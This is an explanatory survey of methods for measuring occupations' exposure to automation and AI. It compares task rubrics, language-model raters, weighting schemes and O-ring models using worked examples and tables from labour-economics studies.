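Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, replaced the occupational averages with what individual workers said they did. They used the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, which records occupations only in broad groups, so several of Frey and Osborne's probabilities could apply to the same worker. Arntz and colleagues dealt with this in three steps:

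1. They gave each American worker all the probabilities that might apply.
2. They fitted an equation that predicts the probability from the worker's tasks and from other characteristics, such as education, pay and sex.
3. They gave more weight to the probabilities that fitted the equation best, and repeated the calculation until the weights settled.

The equation's final prediction was the worker's risk. Only 9% of American workers had a risk of at least 70%. Across 21 countries, the share also averaged 9%, and it ranged from 6% in South Korea to 12% in Austria.

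Arntz and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the variety of work within occupations. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of automation, but only 24% of these clerks do work that involves neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact. They gave retail salespeople a 92% probability, but only 4% do work that involves neither.

However, task variety doesn't account for the whole drop. *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (2017), a follow-up by the same researchers, found that allowing for task variety lowered the American figure from 38% to 9% when everything else stayed the same. The drop from 47% to 38% must have another cause, presumably the change of data.

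Coelli and Borland dispute even the step from 38% to 9%. They argue that it mainly reflects the survey's 39 broad occupational groups and limited task questions, which can't distinguish risky occupations from safe ones. If half the workers in a group are in an occupation with a 95% risk and half are in one with a 25% risk, and the survey's questions don't separate them, the equation will predict about 60% for everyone. The share of workers above 70% then falls from half to zero, even if everyone within each occupation does identical work.

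Osborne and Frey object to including workers' personal characteristics in the equation. Under this method, a taxi driver with a doctorate counts as safer from automation than one without, although a self-driving car could replace either. They also doubt that cashiers' or drivers' tasks differ enough to explain such a large gap, and they expect firms to simplify jobs to suit new machines. The first objection is convincing, but the second is weaker for bookkeepers, whose tasks evidently do differ.

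Even when few jobs are above the cut-off, many more can be just below it. Osborne and Frey point to a later OECD study that put 14% of jobs above a 70% risk of automation and another 32% between 50% and 70%. All of these estimates start from the same 70 labels, so the 9% mostly shows how much the result depends on how researchers extend those labels to other jobs. It isn't independent evidence that machines can do less than Frey and Osborne thought.

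### Twenty-three questions about each activity

Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018), in *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, rated activities instead of whole occupations. The criteria came from interviews with machine-learning experts, according to *How Will Machine Learning Transform the Labor Market*. Online crowd workers rated their agreement with 23 statements about each of O*NET's 2,069 detailed work activities, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One statement was that large digital datasets of inputs and matching outputs exist for the activity or could be created.

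The average answer is the activity's "suitability for machine learning". Each O*NET task takes its score from the activities it belongs to, and each occupation's score is the average for its tasks, weighted by importance. Suppose an occupation has three tasks with scores of 4, 3.5 and 2.5 and importance ratings of 4, 3 and 3. Its score is

(4 × 4 + 3.5 × 3 + 2.5 × 3) / (4 + 3 + 3) = 3.4

Concierges and mechanical drafters had the highest score, 3.9, and massage therapists had the lowest, 2.78. Most occupations contained some suitable tasks, but few if any contained only suitable ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues concluded that firms would redesign jobs more often than automate them completely.

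Averaging task scores leaves little difference between occupations. Half of the occupations score between 3.4 and 3.5, so a change of 0.03 points could move one past more than a hundred others. Scores for individual tasks vary about three times as much, so they are more informative than the ranking of occupations.

### What inventors patent

Webb (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, looked for AI's capabilities in patents. According to Brookings' *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt*, Webb extracted 8,000 verb-object pairs from 16,400 patents. A patent for a system that detects tumours, for example, would give the pair "detect, tumour". An occupation's exposure is higher when the pairs in its task descriptions occur more often in AI patents.

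The method works for any technology that people patent, so Webb first tried it on software and industrial robots. Occupations highly exposed to these technologies lost employment and pay in the relevant periods. Comparing exposure scores with such outcomes is a better test than checking a classifier against its own labels. Webb found that robots mostly affected low-paid jobs and software mostly affected middle-paid ones, and predicted that AI would mostly affect high-paid ones.

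It doesn't follow that AI will reduce employment in those jobs as robots did in others. Matching words can show that an invention and a worker do something similar, but not whether the invention would replace the worker or help them. Patents also leave out methods that companies keep secret or publish freely.

### Abilities as the link

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021), in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*, took a less direct route. They listed ten applications of AI, including image recognition, translation and language modelling, and used crowd workers' judgements of how closely each one is related to O*NET's 52 abilities. Adding up an ability's ten ratings gives its exposure, A. The occupation's score is then

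E = (sum of A × L × I) / (sum of L × I)

where L is the level of the ability that the occupation requires, I is its importance, and both sums run over all 52 abilities. The last step is to standardise the scores.

Suppose there were only two abilities, written comprehension with an A of 6 and stamina with an A of 1. In an office job, written comprehension has a level of 4 and an importance of 4, and stamina has a level of 2 and an importance of 2. The job's score is (6 × 16 + 1 × 4) / (16 + 4) = 5. A manual job with these ratings swapped scores (6 × 4 + 1 × 16) / 20 = 2.

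Seamans (2024) illustrates the index with surgeons and slaughterers, who both need steady hands and dexterity. Slaughterers and meat packers are in the 2nd percentile of exposure. Surgeons score higher because they also need deductive reasoning and other problem-solving abilities that are more closely related to AI.

The formula weights each ability by the level a job requires, without testing whether AI reaches that level. If a job requires a higher level of written comprehension, its exposure rises, even though an AI system has to read better to do the job. A high score therefore means that AI is relevant to the abilities a job needs, but doesn't show that AI is good enough at them.

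Tolan, Pesole and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the occupational impact of AI*, also used abilities as the link, but replaced the ten applications with 328 benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems. They linked the benchmarks to 14 cognitive abilities, and the abilities to 59 general tasks from O*NET and two worker surveys. For example, a program that plays Go well must plan and remember, and many jobs require both abilities.

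Tolan and colleagues measured how much research went into each ability rather than how well AI performed, because benchmark results often jump suddenly, which makes progress hard to compare between fields. They admit that breakthroughs don't always come where researchers put in the most effort. They found that some of the most intensively studied abilities, such as processing images and sound, were linked to tasks that took up relatively little working time in rich countries.

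### Why the rankings differ

The five scores use different definitions of the technology:

| Score | What the researchers assessed | What represents the technology |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Whole occupations | Any computer-controlled equipment, including robots |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Work activities | Machine learning as of about 2018 |
| Webb | Task descriptions | AI patents |
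| Felten and colleagues | Abilities | Ten AI applications |
| Tolan and colleagues | Tasks, through abilities | Research activity on AI benchmarks |

Frey and Osborne's ratings and those of Tolan and colleagues can differ for cashiers without either being wrong. Frey and Osborne's workshop labelled cashiers automatable, while Tolan and colleagues exclude self-checkout machines because they replace cashiers without using AI.

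The scores conflict more directly for concierges. The workshop gave them a 0, but they are tied for the highest score on suitability for machine learning. This is partly because the workshop asked whether machines could do the entire job, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues averaged over its activities.

The scores also differ in how they relate to pay. Frey and Osborne's risk is highest in low-paid jobs, suitability for machine learning is almost unrelated to pay (a correlation of −0.14), and Webb's AI exposure is highest in well-paid jobs. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) compared six exposure models, including those of Brynjolfsson, Webb and Felten, and found that their results differed markedly, although exposure rose with pay in the models published since 2020.

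Steele and Cruz average several models to give career advice. Averaging helps if the models make different errors in measuring the same thing, but it helps less if they measure different technologies. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, a study of job advertisements, instead uses the measures of Felten, Brynjolfsson and Webb separately, which shows whether a result depends on how exposure is defined. Similarly, del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues (2019), in *Automation and occupational mobility*, treat Frey and Osborne's risks as one scenario and suitability for machine learning as another.

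Researchers still use some of these scores, though rubrics written for language models became available in 2023. *AI and Jobs* (Eckhardt and Goldschlag, 2025) uses the Felten index to look for effects on employment. It describes exposure as the number of an occupation's tasks that AI can perform, but the index doesn't count tasks. A later section compares the older scores with records of actual AI use.

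### Frey and Osborne's ranking a decade later

Coelli and Borland compared Frey and Osborne's probabilities with American employment from 2013 to 2018. Occupations with a probability of 100% grew by about 6.6 percentage points less than those with a probability of zero. But when they controlled for whether work was routine or nonroutine and cognitive or manual, the gap shrank to 2.7 points and was no longer statistically significant. The ranking mostly identified clerical and sales work, which the older task categories had already done. It also put personal care aides at high risk, but their number nearly doubled, from 1.14 million to more than 2 million.

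Five years is a short test of something that might take "a decade or two". In 2026 the Chicago Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, published a comparison for 2019 to 2024. It covers only 73 occupations, which come from the top and bottom of a newer ranking of "AI applicability" that Tomlinson and colleagues built from conversations with Microsoft's Copilot:

| Frey and Osborne's risk | Occupations | Average change in employment | Average change in annual pay | Average AI applicability |
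|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 36 | −2.6% | +25.9% | 17.1% |
| Moderate | 18 | −6.3% | +21.4% | 20.7% |
| Low | 19 | +1.9% | +23.5% | 28.1% |

Employment grew only in the low-risk group, as the old ranking would suggest, but it fell most at moderate risk. The averages appear to give every occupation equal weight, so a few unusual ones can shift them a lot. Without fashion and other models, whose number rose by 131%, the high-risk average would be about −6.4%. In the low-risk group, a 79% fall for "surgical assistants/physician assistants" looks like a change in occupational categories rather than in jobs. Without it, the low-risk average would be about +6.4%. These exclusions make the old ranking look better, but 73 occupations from the extremes of another ranking are a poor sample of the economy, and the period includes the pandemic.

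AI applicability shows the opposite pattern and is highest in the group Frey and Osborne considered safest. Mathematicians have an automation risk of 4.7% and an AI applicability of 39%, while roofers' helpers have a risk of 72% and an applicability of 1%. Frey and Osborne foresaw software that could write programs from a person's specification, but their classifier used only the nine bottleneck ratings and gave web developers a risk of 4.2%.

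Telemarketers and switchboard operators score high on both measures, and each lost about half its jobs between 2019 and 2024. Chatbots may have contributed towards the end of the period, but recorded menus and automatic call routing could do some of this work before 2019.

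## Rating tasks one by one with a rubric

After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, researchers could try a language model on a task instead of inferring from patents or abilities what AI might do. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) introduced a rubric, a set of rules for labelling tasks by their exposure to language models. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Later researchers have mostly revised this rubric, applied it with other models or tried to replace it.

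### Halving the time

A task counts as exposed if AI can at least halve the time it takes with no loss of quality. Quality counts as equal if the person who receives the work wouldn't notice or care that AI had helped. The rater imagines a worker of average expertise with a laptop and any software the task description mentions. The rater also assumes that the AI model can take in about 2,000 words and has no information about the past year unless the worker supplies it.

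| Class | Meaning | Example from the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | AI would not halve the time, or would lower the quality | Repairing products that failed an inspection |
| E1 | A language model alone would halve the time | Summarising a medium-length document |
| E2 | The model alone would not, but further software built on it could | Searching all earlier cases in an area of law |
| E3 | The model would also have to read or create images | Reading text from a PDF |

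Eloundou and colleagues combine E3 with E2 in all their results. They call the 50% threshold somewhat arbitrary, and chose a high one partly because they expected real savings to fall short of the estimates. A task therefore counts the same whether AI cuts the time it takes by 40% or not at all.

The rule for E2 is the loosest, because a task qualifies if suitable software is "easy to imagine". The rubric's examples include booking a restaurant table, negotiating a contract and prescribing allergy medicine. To book a table, a model needs only a connection to a booking website. A negotiation might go faster if each side wrote down its position and a model proposed a settlement, but both sides would have to accept this process. A model can suggest a prescription, but a doctor must still decide. Only the restaurant booking depends mainly on software, while the other two also depend on people's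 habits and professional duties, which better software may not change.

### People and GPT-4 as raters

People rated O\*NET's detailed work activities and some of its tasks. The researchers labelled the clearly physical activities themselves, and contractors who had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models labelled the rest. The contractors mostly didn't know which occupation an activity belonged to. "Execute sales or other financial transactions", for example, applies both to a casino cashier who cashes cheques at a counter and to an online merchant who e-mails confirmations, so one label can't suit both. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that good labels would require people who know the occupation well.

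An early version of GPT-4 then rated all 19,265 tasks in O\*NET, and it did receive the name of each task's occupation. The researchers had adjusted its instructions to make its ratings better match a sample of human labels, so its ratings are not fully independent of the human ones.

People and GPT-4 agreed on 80.8% of tasks about whether a model alone would halve the time. This sounds high, but people labelled only 15% of tasks E1 and GPT-4 only 14%. If both had given out their labels at random, they would still have agreed on about 75% of tasks, mostly because both would have said no:

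0.15 × 0.14 + 0.85 × 0.86 ≈ 0.75

The same calculation for tasks in any of the exposed classes gives a much better result:

| Question | Actual agreement | Agreement by chance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would a model alone halve the time? | 80.8% | About 75% | 0.22 |
| Would a model halve it, with further software if necessary? | 82.1% | About 50% | 0.65 |

People and GPT-4 therefore largely agreed on which tasks AI could speed up somehow, but hardly agreed on which ones it could speed up without further software. The boundary between E1 and E2 is the least reliable part of the labels. How much this affects a score depends on how the score counts E2 tasks.

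### Half credit for further software

Eloundou and colleagues calculated three scores for each occupation, which differ only in the credit c for tasks that need further software:

score = (share of E1 tasks) + c × (share of E2 and E3 tasks)

The score with c = 0 serves as a lower bound and the score with c = 1 as an upper bound. The main score uses c = 0.5 to allow for the extra investment the software would require. The value 0.5 is a convention, not an estimate of the amount of software that companies will build.

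Take an invented job with five equally important tasks, of which one is E1, two are E2 and two are E0:

- With no credit, it scores 1/5 = 0.2.
- With half credit, it scores 1/5 + 0.5 × 2/5 = 0.4.
- With full credit, it scores 1/5 + 2/5 = 0.6.

If "highly exposed" means a score above 0.5, this job qualifies only when the credit is above 0.75, even though the job and the technology are the same at any credit.

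Half credit also affects such counts because E2 tasks, which each score 0.5, can pull a job's average towards 0.5 but never past it. A job scores above 0.5 only if its E1 tasks outweigh its E0 tasks. The invented job has one E1 task and two E0 tasks, so it would stay below 0.5 even with twenty E2 tasks.

The study's best-known results use the half-credit score. About 80% of American workers were in occupations that scored at least 0.1, and about 19% were in occupations that scored at least 0.5. Eloundou and colleagues describe the 19% as workers who may see at least half of their tasks affected. But an occupation can reach 0.5 because a model alone could speed up half of its tasks, or because a model could speed up all of them once somebody builds the software. In the human ratings, the share of workers with more than half of their tasks exposed is 3% if tasks that need such software get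 no credit, and 49% if they get full credit.

### New raters for old labels

The 2023 labels refer to models like those then available in ChatGPT, which belonged to the GPT-3.5 family. Today's chatbots search the web, read long documents and work in a browser or a spreadsheet, so some tasks that needed further software in 2023 no longer do. Economists nevertheless still use the old labels in studies of employment, as Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) point out in *Who Counts as Exposed?*

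A newer model can easily repeat the ratings, but the results depend heavily on which model does it. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave the same rubric and tasks to three leading models. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement on the labels was as low as 57%. One county-level estimate of AI's effect on the labour market was negative and statistically significant with one model's ratings, but positive and insignificant with another's.

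Yin and colleagues call the approach circular because the technology under study is also the measuring instrument. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, they recommend using ratings from several models. This would show how much the models disagree but would not correct a mistake they all make.

Even a single model can be inconsistent. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* found that raising a model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are, from 0 to 1 changed more than 20% of its labels. When the model received outside evidence and a fixed procedure for reasoning, fewer than 1.6% changed. This made the labels much more consistent, though not necessarily more accurate.

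### Seven models, with and without evidence

Mouchel and colleagues extended this approach with seven open models from six developers, which anyone can download to repeat the ratings. The models rated all 18,796 pairs of occupation and task in a recent release of O\*NET. Each was small enough to run on a single graphics processor, so the models were judging systems more capable than themselves.

In their 2026 rubric, the researchers kept the four classes and the 50% test but changed the imagined AI to an agent that can plan several steps, browse the web and use ordinary office software through the worker's accounts. A task is now E2 only if this agent needs further software, such as a direct connection to a company's internal databases.

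Each model rated every task twice. In one round it received only the occupation, the task and the related work activities. In the other it also received evidence: up to five passages from news articles and research abstracts, and six O\*NET ratings of working conditions, such as how often workers talk face to face. It then had to split the task into two to five steps and base the label on the steps that take most of the time.

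Mouchel and colleagues combined the seven ratings into a plain average and a weighted average. They chose the weights to match records of the tasks for which people use Anthropic's Claude. One model, Qwen3, received 51% of the weight, and two models received none. If Qwen3 labelled a task E0 and all the others labelled it E1, the plain average would be 6/7, or about 0.86, but the weighted average would be 0.49.

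This produced four versions of the index. To turn task ratings into occupation scores, the researchers weighted each task by its estimated share of working time. With half credit for further software, the results are as follows:

| Ratings | Average task score | Workers in occupations above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels from 2023 | 0.348 | 36.2 million |
| Seven models, no evidence, plain average | 0.465 | 69.0 million |
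| Seven models, no evidence, fitted to Claude usage | 0.377 | 49.9 million |
| Seven models, with evidence, plain average | 0.311 | 39.0 million |
| Seven models, with evidence, fitted to Claude usage | 0.257 | 30.1 million |

The count for the 2023 labels is about 28% of workers, while Eloundou and colleagues reported 19%. The counts probably differ because Mouchel and colleagues used GPT-4's labels instead of the human ones and weighted the tasks differently.

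Without evidence, the new models gave higher exposure ratings than GPT-4 had. Adding evidence lowered the estimated number of highly exposed workers by 30 million in the unfitted version and by almost 20 million in the fitted one. The study can't show which part of the evidence lowered the estimates, because the models received the passages, the working conditions and the step-by-step procedure together.

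Fitting the index to Claude usage lowered the scores again, but that doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. About 92% of the tasks had no recorded use, so the fit favoured Qwen3, which gave the lowest ratings. People may do some of those tasks with other AI products. The usage measure also counts only tasks that the 2023 labels marked as exposed, so it can't reveal tasks that those labels wrongly left out.

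The ratings can be checked without Claude by comparing physical and non-physical tasks. In pairs with one of each, the non-physical task scored higher about 82% of the time under the 2023 labels and 87% to 92% of the time under the four new versions, counting ties as half. In pairs where only one task had recorded Claude use, that task scored higher 77% of the time under the old labels and 79% to 82% of the time under the new versions. Much of this second gain came from the finer scale of the new scores, and it disappeared when the researchers rounded them to the old three values.

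The old labels did worst at telling E1 and E2 tasks apart. Among tasks in the exposed classes, they ranked those that people use Claude for above the others only 54% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The new versions did so 64% to 67% of the time. This result and the weak agreement between people and GPT-4 are good evidence that the 2023 labels identify exposed tasks fairly well but are a poor guide to which of those tasks a model can do without further software.

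In these tests, adding evidence mainly changed how high the scores were. It did not improve the ranking of tasks, and it made the scores slightly worse at separating physical from non-physical tasks. People with experience of the occupations have not yet checked the labels, so nobody knows which version's scores are closest to the correct level.

### From 5.5 million workers to 74.1 million

Mouchel and colleagues then varied the credit for further software while keeping every label the same. The table gives the number of American workers, in millions, in occupations that score above 0.5:

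| Credit for further software | 2023 labels | New index, with evidence | New index, with evidence and fitted to Claude usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

With the 2023 labels, the share of highly exposed workers ranges from about 4% to 57%, depending on how much credit E2 and E3 tasks receive. The new index is less sensitive to that credit because it puts fewer tasks in those two classes. GPT-4 placed 41% of tasks in E2 or E3 in 2023, while the new models placed 12% to 24% there when they had evidence. Six of the seven new models also labelled more tasks E1 than GPT-4 did.

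The credit even determines which set of ratings implies more exposure. Both new versions count more highly exposed workers than the 2023 labels do when there is no credit, but far fewer when there is full credit. A researcher who reports only the half-credit figures could conclude that exposure was lower than people thought in 2023, while one who counts only E1 tasks could conclude that it was higher.

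Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle how much credit to give E2 tasks, because the answer depends on the purpose of the index. This is true of a general measure of exposure. Someone who wants to know what workers can do with AI this month should give little or no credit, while someone planning a ten-year training programme has reason to give more. But if the purpose specifies a date, evidence can help, because researchers can later check how many E2 tasks still need further software.

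The new labels allow only a rough version of this check, because the rubric and the raters changed along with the technology. Of the tasks that GPT-4 labelled E2 in 2023, the new index with evidence and fitting puts 18% in E1, leaves 41% in E2 or E3 and moves 41% to E0. For many of these tasks, the software that GPT-4 had rated as possible seemed less plausible to the new raters.

### Court reporters and paralegals

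Changing the ratings affected some occupations much more than others. The score for court reporters, who make a written record of hearings, fell from 0.96 with the 2023 labels to 0.21 in the fitted index with evidence. The score for general paediatricians fell from 0.48 to 0.05. Scores rose from 0.53 to 0.86 for paralegals and from 0.50 to 0.89 for market research analysts.

The occupations that fell most require physical work or live interaction. GPT-4 had often based its label on the words involved in a task, while the new rubric puts more weight on what takes up the worker's time. For example, GPT-4 gave an E1 to flight attendants announcing delays and to phlebotomists explaining how they will take blood. The new index puts both tasks in E0, because the worker still has to speak to the passengers or the patient even if a model writes the words.

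Paralegals do much of their work with documents, and AI agents can now do more of that work using a browser and ordinary office software. The new index also raised similar tasks in related occupations from E2 to E1, including preparing legal briefs and reading the documents in a court case.

The score for court reporters also shows a weakness of the time test. Because the test measures how much time a worker saves, it can give a low score to a task that a machine could take over completely. A hearing lasts as long whether or not the reporter has AI, so AI can't halve the time spent recording it. But a court that used automatic transcription might not need the reporter in the room at all.

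The new index also misses some tasks for which people already use AI. Of the 1,288 tasks with recorded Claude use, the fitted version puts 304, or 24%, in E0. One example is critical care nurses documenting patients' medical histories. People may use AI for part of such a task without halving the total time, so an E0 label doesn't mean AI is useless for it.

These revisions would affect who receives help. Among the lowest-paid fifth of workers, the share in occupations scoring above 0.5 falls from 4.7% under the 2023 labels to 0.5% under the fitted index with evidence. Among the highest-paid fifth, it rises from 34.2% to 38.4%. Much of this shift comes from fitting the index to Claude usage, which is concentrated in well-paid office work. Mouchel and colleagues therefore recommend the unfitted version for describing what AI can do.

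### Tasks that AI could learn

Both versions of the rubric describe the AI of a particular year. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) instead estimated which tasks developers could train a model to perform through reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task many times and the scores for its attempts are used to adjust it towards the methods that worked. This training is easiest when a computer can simulate the task cheaply and check the result.

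A language model first decided whether each of 17,951 O\*NET tasks requires substantial physical work. If so, the task scored zero, which happened to 43.9% of them. The model rated the remaining tasks from 1 to 10 on eight features, including how reliably someone can check the result, how cheaply a computer can simulate the task and how quickly feedback arrives. The task's score is

R = (m − 1) / 9 × 100

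where m is the average of the eight ratings. An average rating of 5.5, for example, gives a score of 50. Data entry keyers had the highest occupational score, 76, and 47 occupations, including dishwashers and stonemasons, scored zero.

This index has a correlation of 0.91 with the half-credit score from GPT-4's 2023 labels, largely because both measures give low scores to physical work. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink removed the physical tasks from both, the correlation fell to 0.38. With two other models as raters, it was at most 0.43.

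Among the non-physical tasks, the correlation also depends on the credit given for further software. It is 0.55 when only E1 tasks count and almost exactly zero when E2 tasks receive full credit. With full credit, most desk work probably counts as exposed, so the score can't show which desk jobs would be easier for AI to learn. Some of the drop may also be noise, because a manual job may have only two or three non-physical tasks left to average.

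The two measures differ most clearly for jobs that involve monitoring equipment. Power plant operators and railway conductors had below-average exposure in 2023 because they write little, but they score high on the new index because their decisions have clear results and instruments give immediate feedback. When only non-physical tasks are counted, editors and physicists score high on exposure and low on the new index, because a language model can save them time but a computer can't easily judge whether an article is good or a theory is promising.

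The old rubric thus measures how much a model helps with work that consists largely of text, and is much less informative about which tasks AI could learn through practice. But the new index is still a forecast. Its raters were language models that had to consider methods likely to become available within five years, and Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink have not yet compared it with the tasks that companies automate. The index also does not account for the consequences of mistakes, which could delay automation in a power plant long after a model has learned to run a simulated one.

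### Timing each step of a task

A rater who gives a task a single label doesn't have to explain where the time savings come from. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, tried to make this explicit by having a language model play a worker in an interview:

1. The simulated worker describes their job and the task, splits the task into steps and estimates how long each step takes.
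2. The worker receives an example of a request to a chatbot and the chatbot's answer.
3. The worker estimates how many minutes a chatbot with these abilities would save on each step.
4. The researchers add up the minutes, repeat the interview twice and take the middle of the three results.

In one interview, a simulated programmer estimated that AI would save 25 of the 60 minutes needed to draw a workflow diagram and 25 of the 45 minutes needed to outline an algorithm. If these were the only steps, AI would save 50 of the 105 minutes, or 48%. Wan and colleagues would call this moderate exposure, which ranges from 25% to just under 50%.

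One study simulated work and compared the results with Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger's 2026 update of the rubric, which correlates strongly with the original. With the updated rubric, 68.7% of occupations had at least moderate exposure in half or more of their tasks, compared with only 46.6% in the simulation. The methods disagreed, for example, on taking reservations in a restaurant. The rubric gave a time saving of 80% to 100%, but the simulation gave at most 25%, because a chatbot that isn't connected to the booking system can't update the waiting list or call customers.

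Wan and colleagues also tested how well O\*NET's ratings of basic skills and programming explain each occupation's exposure. R-squared is the share of the variation between occupations that the skills explain, from 0 to 1:

| Tasks counted as exposed | Simulated work | Updated rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or high (at least 25% of time saved) | 0.718 | 0.738 |
| High only (at least 50% of time saved) | 0.085 | 0.528 |

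Both methods link moderate exposure to reading, writing and similar skills, but their results for high exposure are very different. With the rubric, an occupation's skills predict about half of the variation in high exposure, and programming is the best single predictor, with a correlation of 0.52. In the simulation, the correlation with programming is only 0.09.

High ratings from the rubric may partly reflect a general impression of the job, such as the idea that AI is good at programming. The simulated worker also has to consider the meetings, reviews and company systems that surround the code. These vary between jobs with similar skills, which would lower R-squared, but so would random error. The simulation gives fewer tasks a high rating, so a few doubtful estimates could change an occupation's score considerably.

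The methods also make different assumptions about software. Apart from the limits of chatbots themselves, such as being unable to do physical work, the main obstacles in the simulations were privacy rules and companies' own computer systems. Under the original rubric, a rater could often imagine software that overcomes these obstacles and label the task E2. The simulated worker has only a chatbot, so the task gets little or no credit for software that somebody might build later. This difference and the closer attention to individual steps probably explain part of the gap between the methods.

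The step-by-step record makes mistakes easier to find. For example, a programmer could object that the diagram takes ten minutes rather than sixty. But the time estimates come from a language model playing a worker, and Wan and colleagues did not time real workers doing the same tasks.

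## From task ratings to a score for a whole job

Once every task has a rating, researchers combine the ratings into one score for the occupation. The usual method is a weighted sum:

exposure = sum of (weight of the task × rating of the task)

The weights within an occupation add up to 1. Ideally, each weight would be the task share, the fraction of working time spent on the task. O*NET doesn't record task shares, so researchers use substitutes.

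### Four kinds of weights

Eloundou and colleagues weighted all tasks equally or gave core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues weighted tasks by O*NET's importance ratings. According to Mouchel and colleagues, Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic had Claude estimate how much time workers spend on each task. Mouchel and colleagues used shares calculated from O*NET's frequency ratings.

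Take again the invented job with one E1 task, two E2 tasks and two E0 tasks, and half credit for E2. Suppose that the two E0 tasks are the main part of the job:

| Weights | Assumption about the five tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Each counts for 20% | 0.40 |
| Importance | The E0 tasks rate 5 and the others 3 | 0.32 |
| Core and supplemental | The E0 tasks are core and count double | 0.29 |
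| Time | The E0 tasks take 35% of the time each and the others 10% each | 0.20 |

The score halves between the first row and the last, although no task's rating has changed. Importance and core weights move the score in the right direction, but their effect is limited. A core task counts at most twice as much as a supplemental one, and the importance scale allows a ratio of at most five to one. The time workers spend on two tasks can differ by much more.

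### Task shares from frequency ratings

Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, estimate task shares from O*NET's survey of how often workers do each task:

1. They combine the share of workers who do the task at all with the frequencies those workers report.
2. They convert each step of the frequency scale into a number of times per year, from 1 for "yearly or less" through 260 for "daily" to 2,080 for "hourly or more".
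3. They calculate the average number of times per year across all workers in the occupation, counting those who never do the task as zero.
4. They divide this number by the total for all the occupation's tasks.

Suppose 80% of an occupation's workers do a task, half of them daily (260 times a year) and half "more than weekly" (counted as 104 times a year). The average across all workers is 0.8 × (0.5 × 260 + 0.5 × 104), or about 146 times a year. If the averages for all the occupation's tasks add up to 1,460, this task's share is 10%.

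The result is a share of working time only if every task in the occupation takes the same amount of time each time it is done. Some jobs are far from meeting this condition. The paralegal in the earlier example checks a calendar for five minutes a day and prepares for trial for two weeks, twice a year. That adds up to about 22 hours a year on the calendar and 160 on trial preparation. The method counts the calendar 260 times and trial preparation 4 times, so it gives the calendar 65 times the weight.

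Bouquet and Sheffi tested this assumption by supposing that nonroutine tasks take longer than routine ones. The original shares explained 86% of the variation in the new ones when nonroutine tasks took twice as long, and 56% when they took five times as long. They think durations are unlikely to differ by more than ten to one, but the paralegal's two tasks differ by almost a thousand to one. The test also used the same multiplier for all nonroutine tasks, so it would change nothing in an occupation where every task is nonroutine.

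By this method, an occupation's three largest tasks make up 31% of its work on average, and the five largest make up 46%. The median occupation has 19 tasks, so three of them would make up about 16% if all had equal shares. Work is therefore fairly concentrated in a few tasks, though the largest task averages only 12%. Some of the concentration may come from the assumption about duration, because tasks that people do every hour are often short.

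The shares can also express exposure as a percentage of the economy's work or wages. With GPT-4's labels from 2023, E2 tasks make up 42% of American work but 51% of the wage bill, while E0 tasks make up 43% of the work and 34% of the wage bill. E1 tasks make up 15% of both. These wage figures assume that an hour in a given job is worth the same whichever task the worker is doing.

Researchers can't treat the weights as interchangeable, because changing them can reverse a result. With the frequency-based shares, workers whose jobs are more concentrated on a few tasks earn about 6% more for each standard deviation of concentration, but with importance weights they earn about 4% less. Bouquet and Sheffi take the positive link as support for their shares because specialised work should pay better. This support is weak, since a measure can give the expected result and still be inaccurate.

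### When tasks depend on one another

A more basic problem is that any weighted sum treats tasks as separate, so AI's help with one task adds the same amount to the score whatever happens to the others. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) instead assume that the qualities of a job's tasks multiply, so one badly done task spoils the whole product. The economist Michael Kremer introduced this idea in 1993 and named it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

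In their model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the rest and do them better. Suppose a job has four tasks and the worker has eight hours. Two hours on a task gives it a quality of 1, and quality rises in proportion to time. Output is the product of the four qualities, so without machines it is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If a machine does one task with a quality of 1, the worker has 2.67 hours for each of the other three, and the quality of each rises to 1.33. Output is then 1 × 1.33 × 1.33 × 1.33, or about 2.37.

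| Tasks done by machine | Hours for each remaining task | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.67 | 2.37 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | No worker needed | 1 |

The worker is most productive when machines do half or three-quarters of the tasks, which is when an exposure score would make the job look at risk. Gans and Goldfarb find that workers' income can rise under partial automation because the remaining tasks become more valuable. They conclude that exposure indices that add up task scores will overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another in this way. But in the example, the gain ends abruptly once a machine can do the fourth task, because the firm no longer needs the worker.

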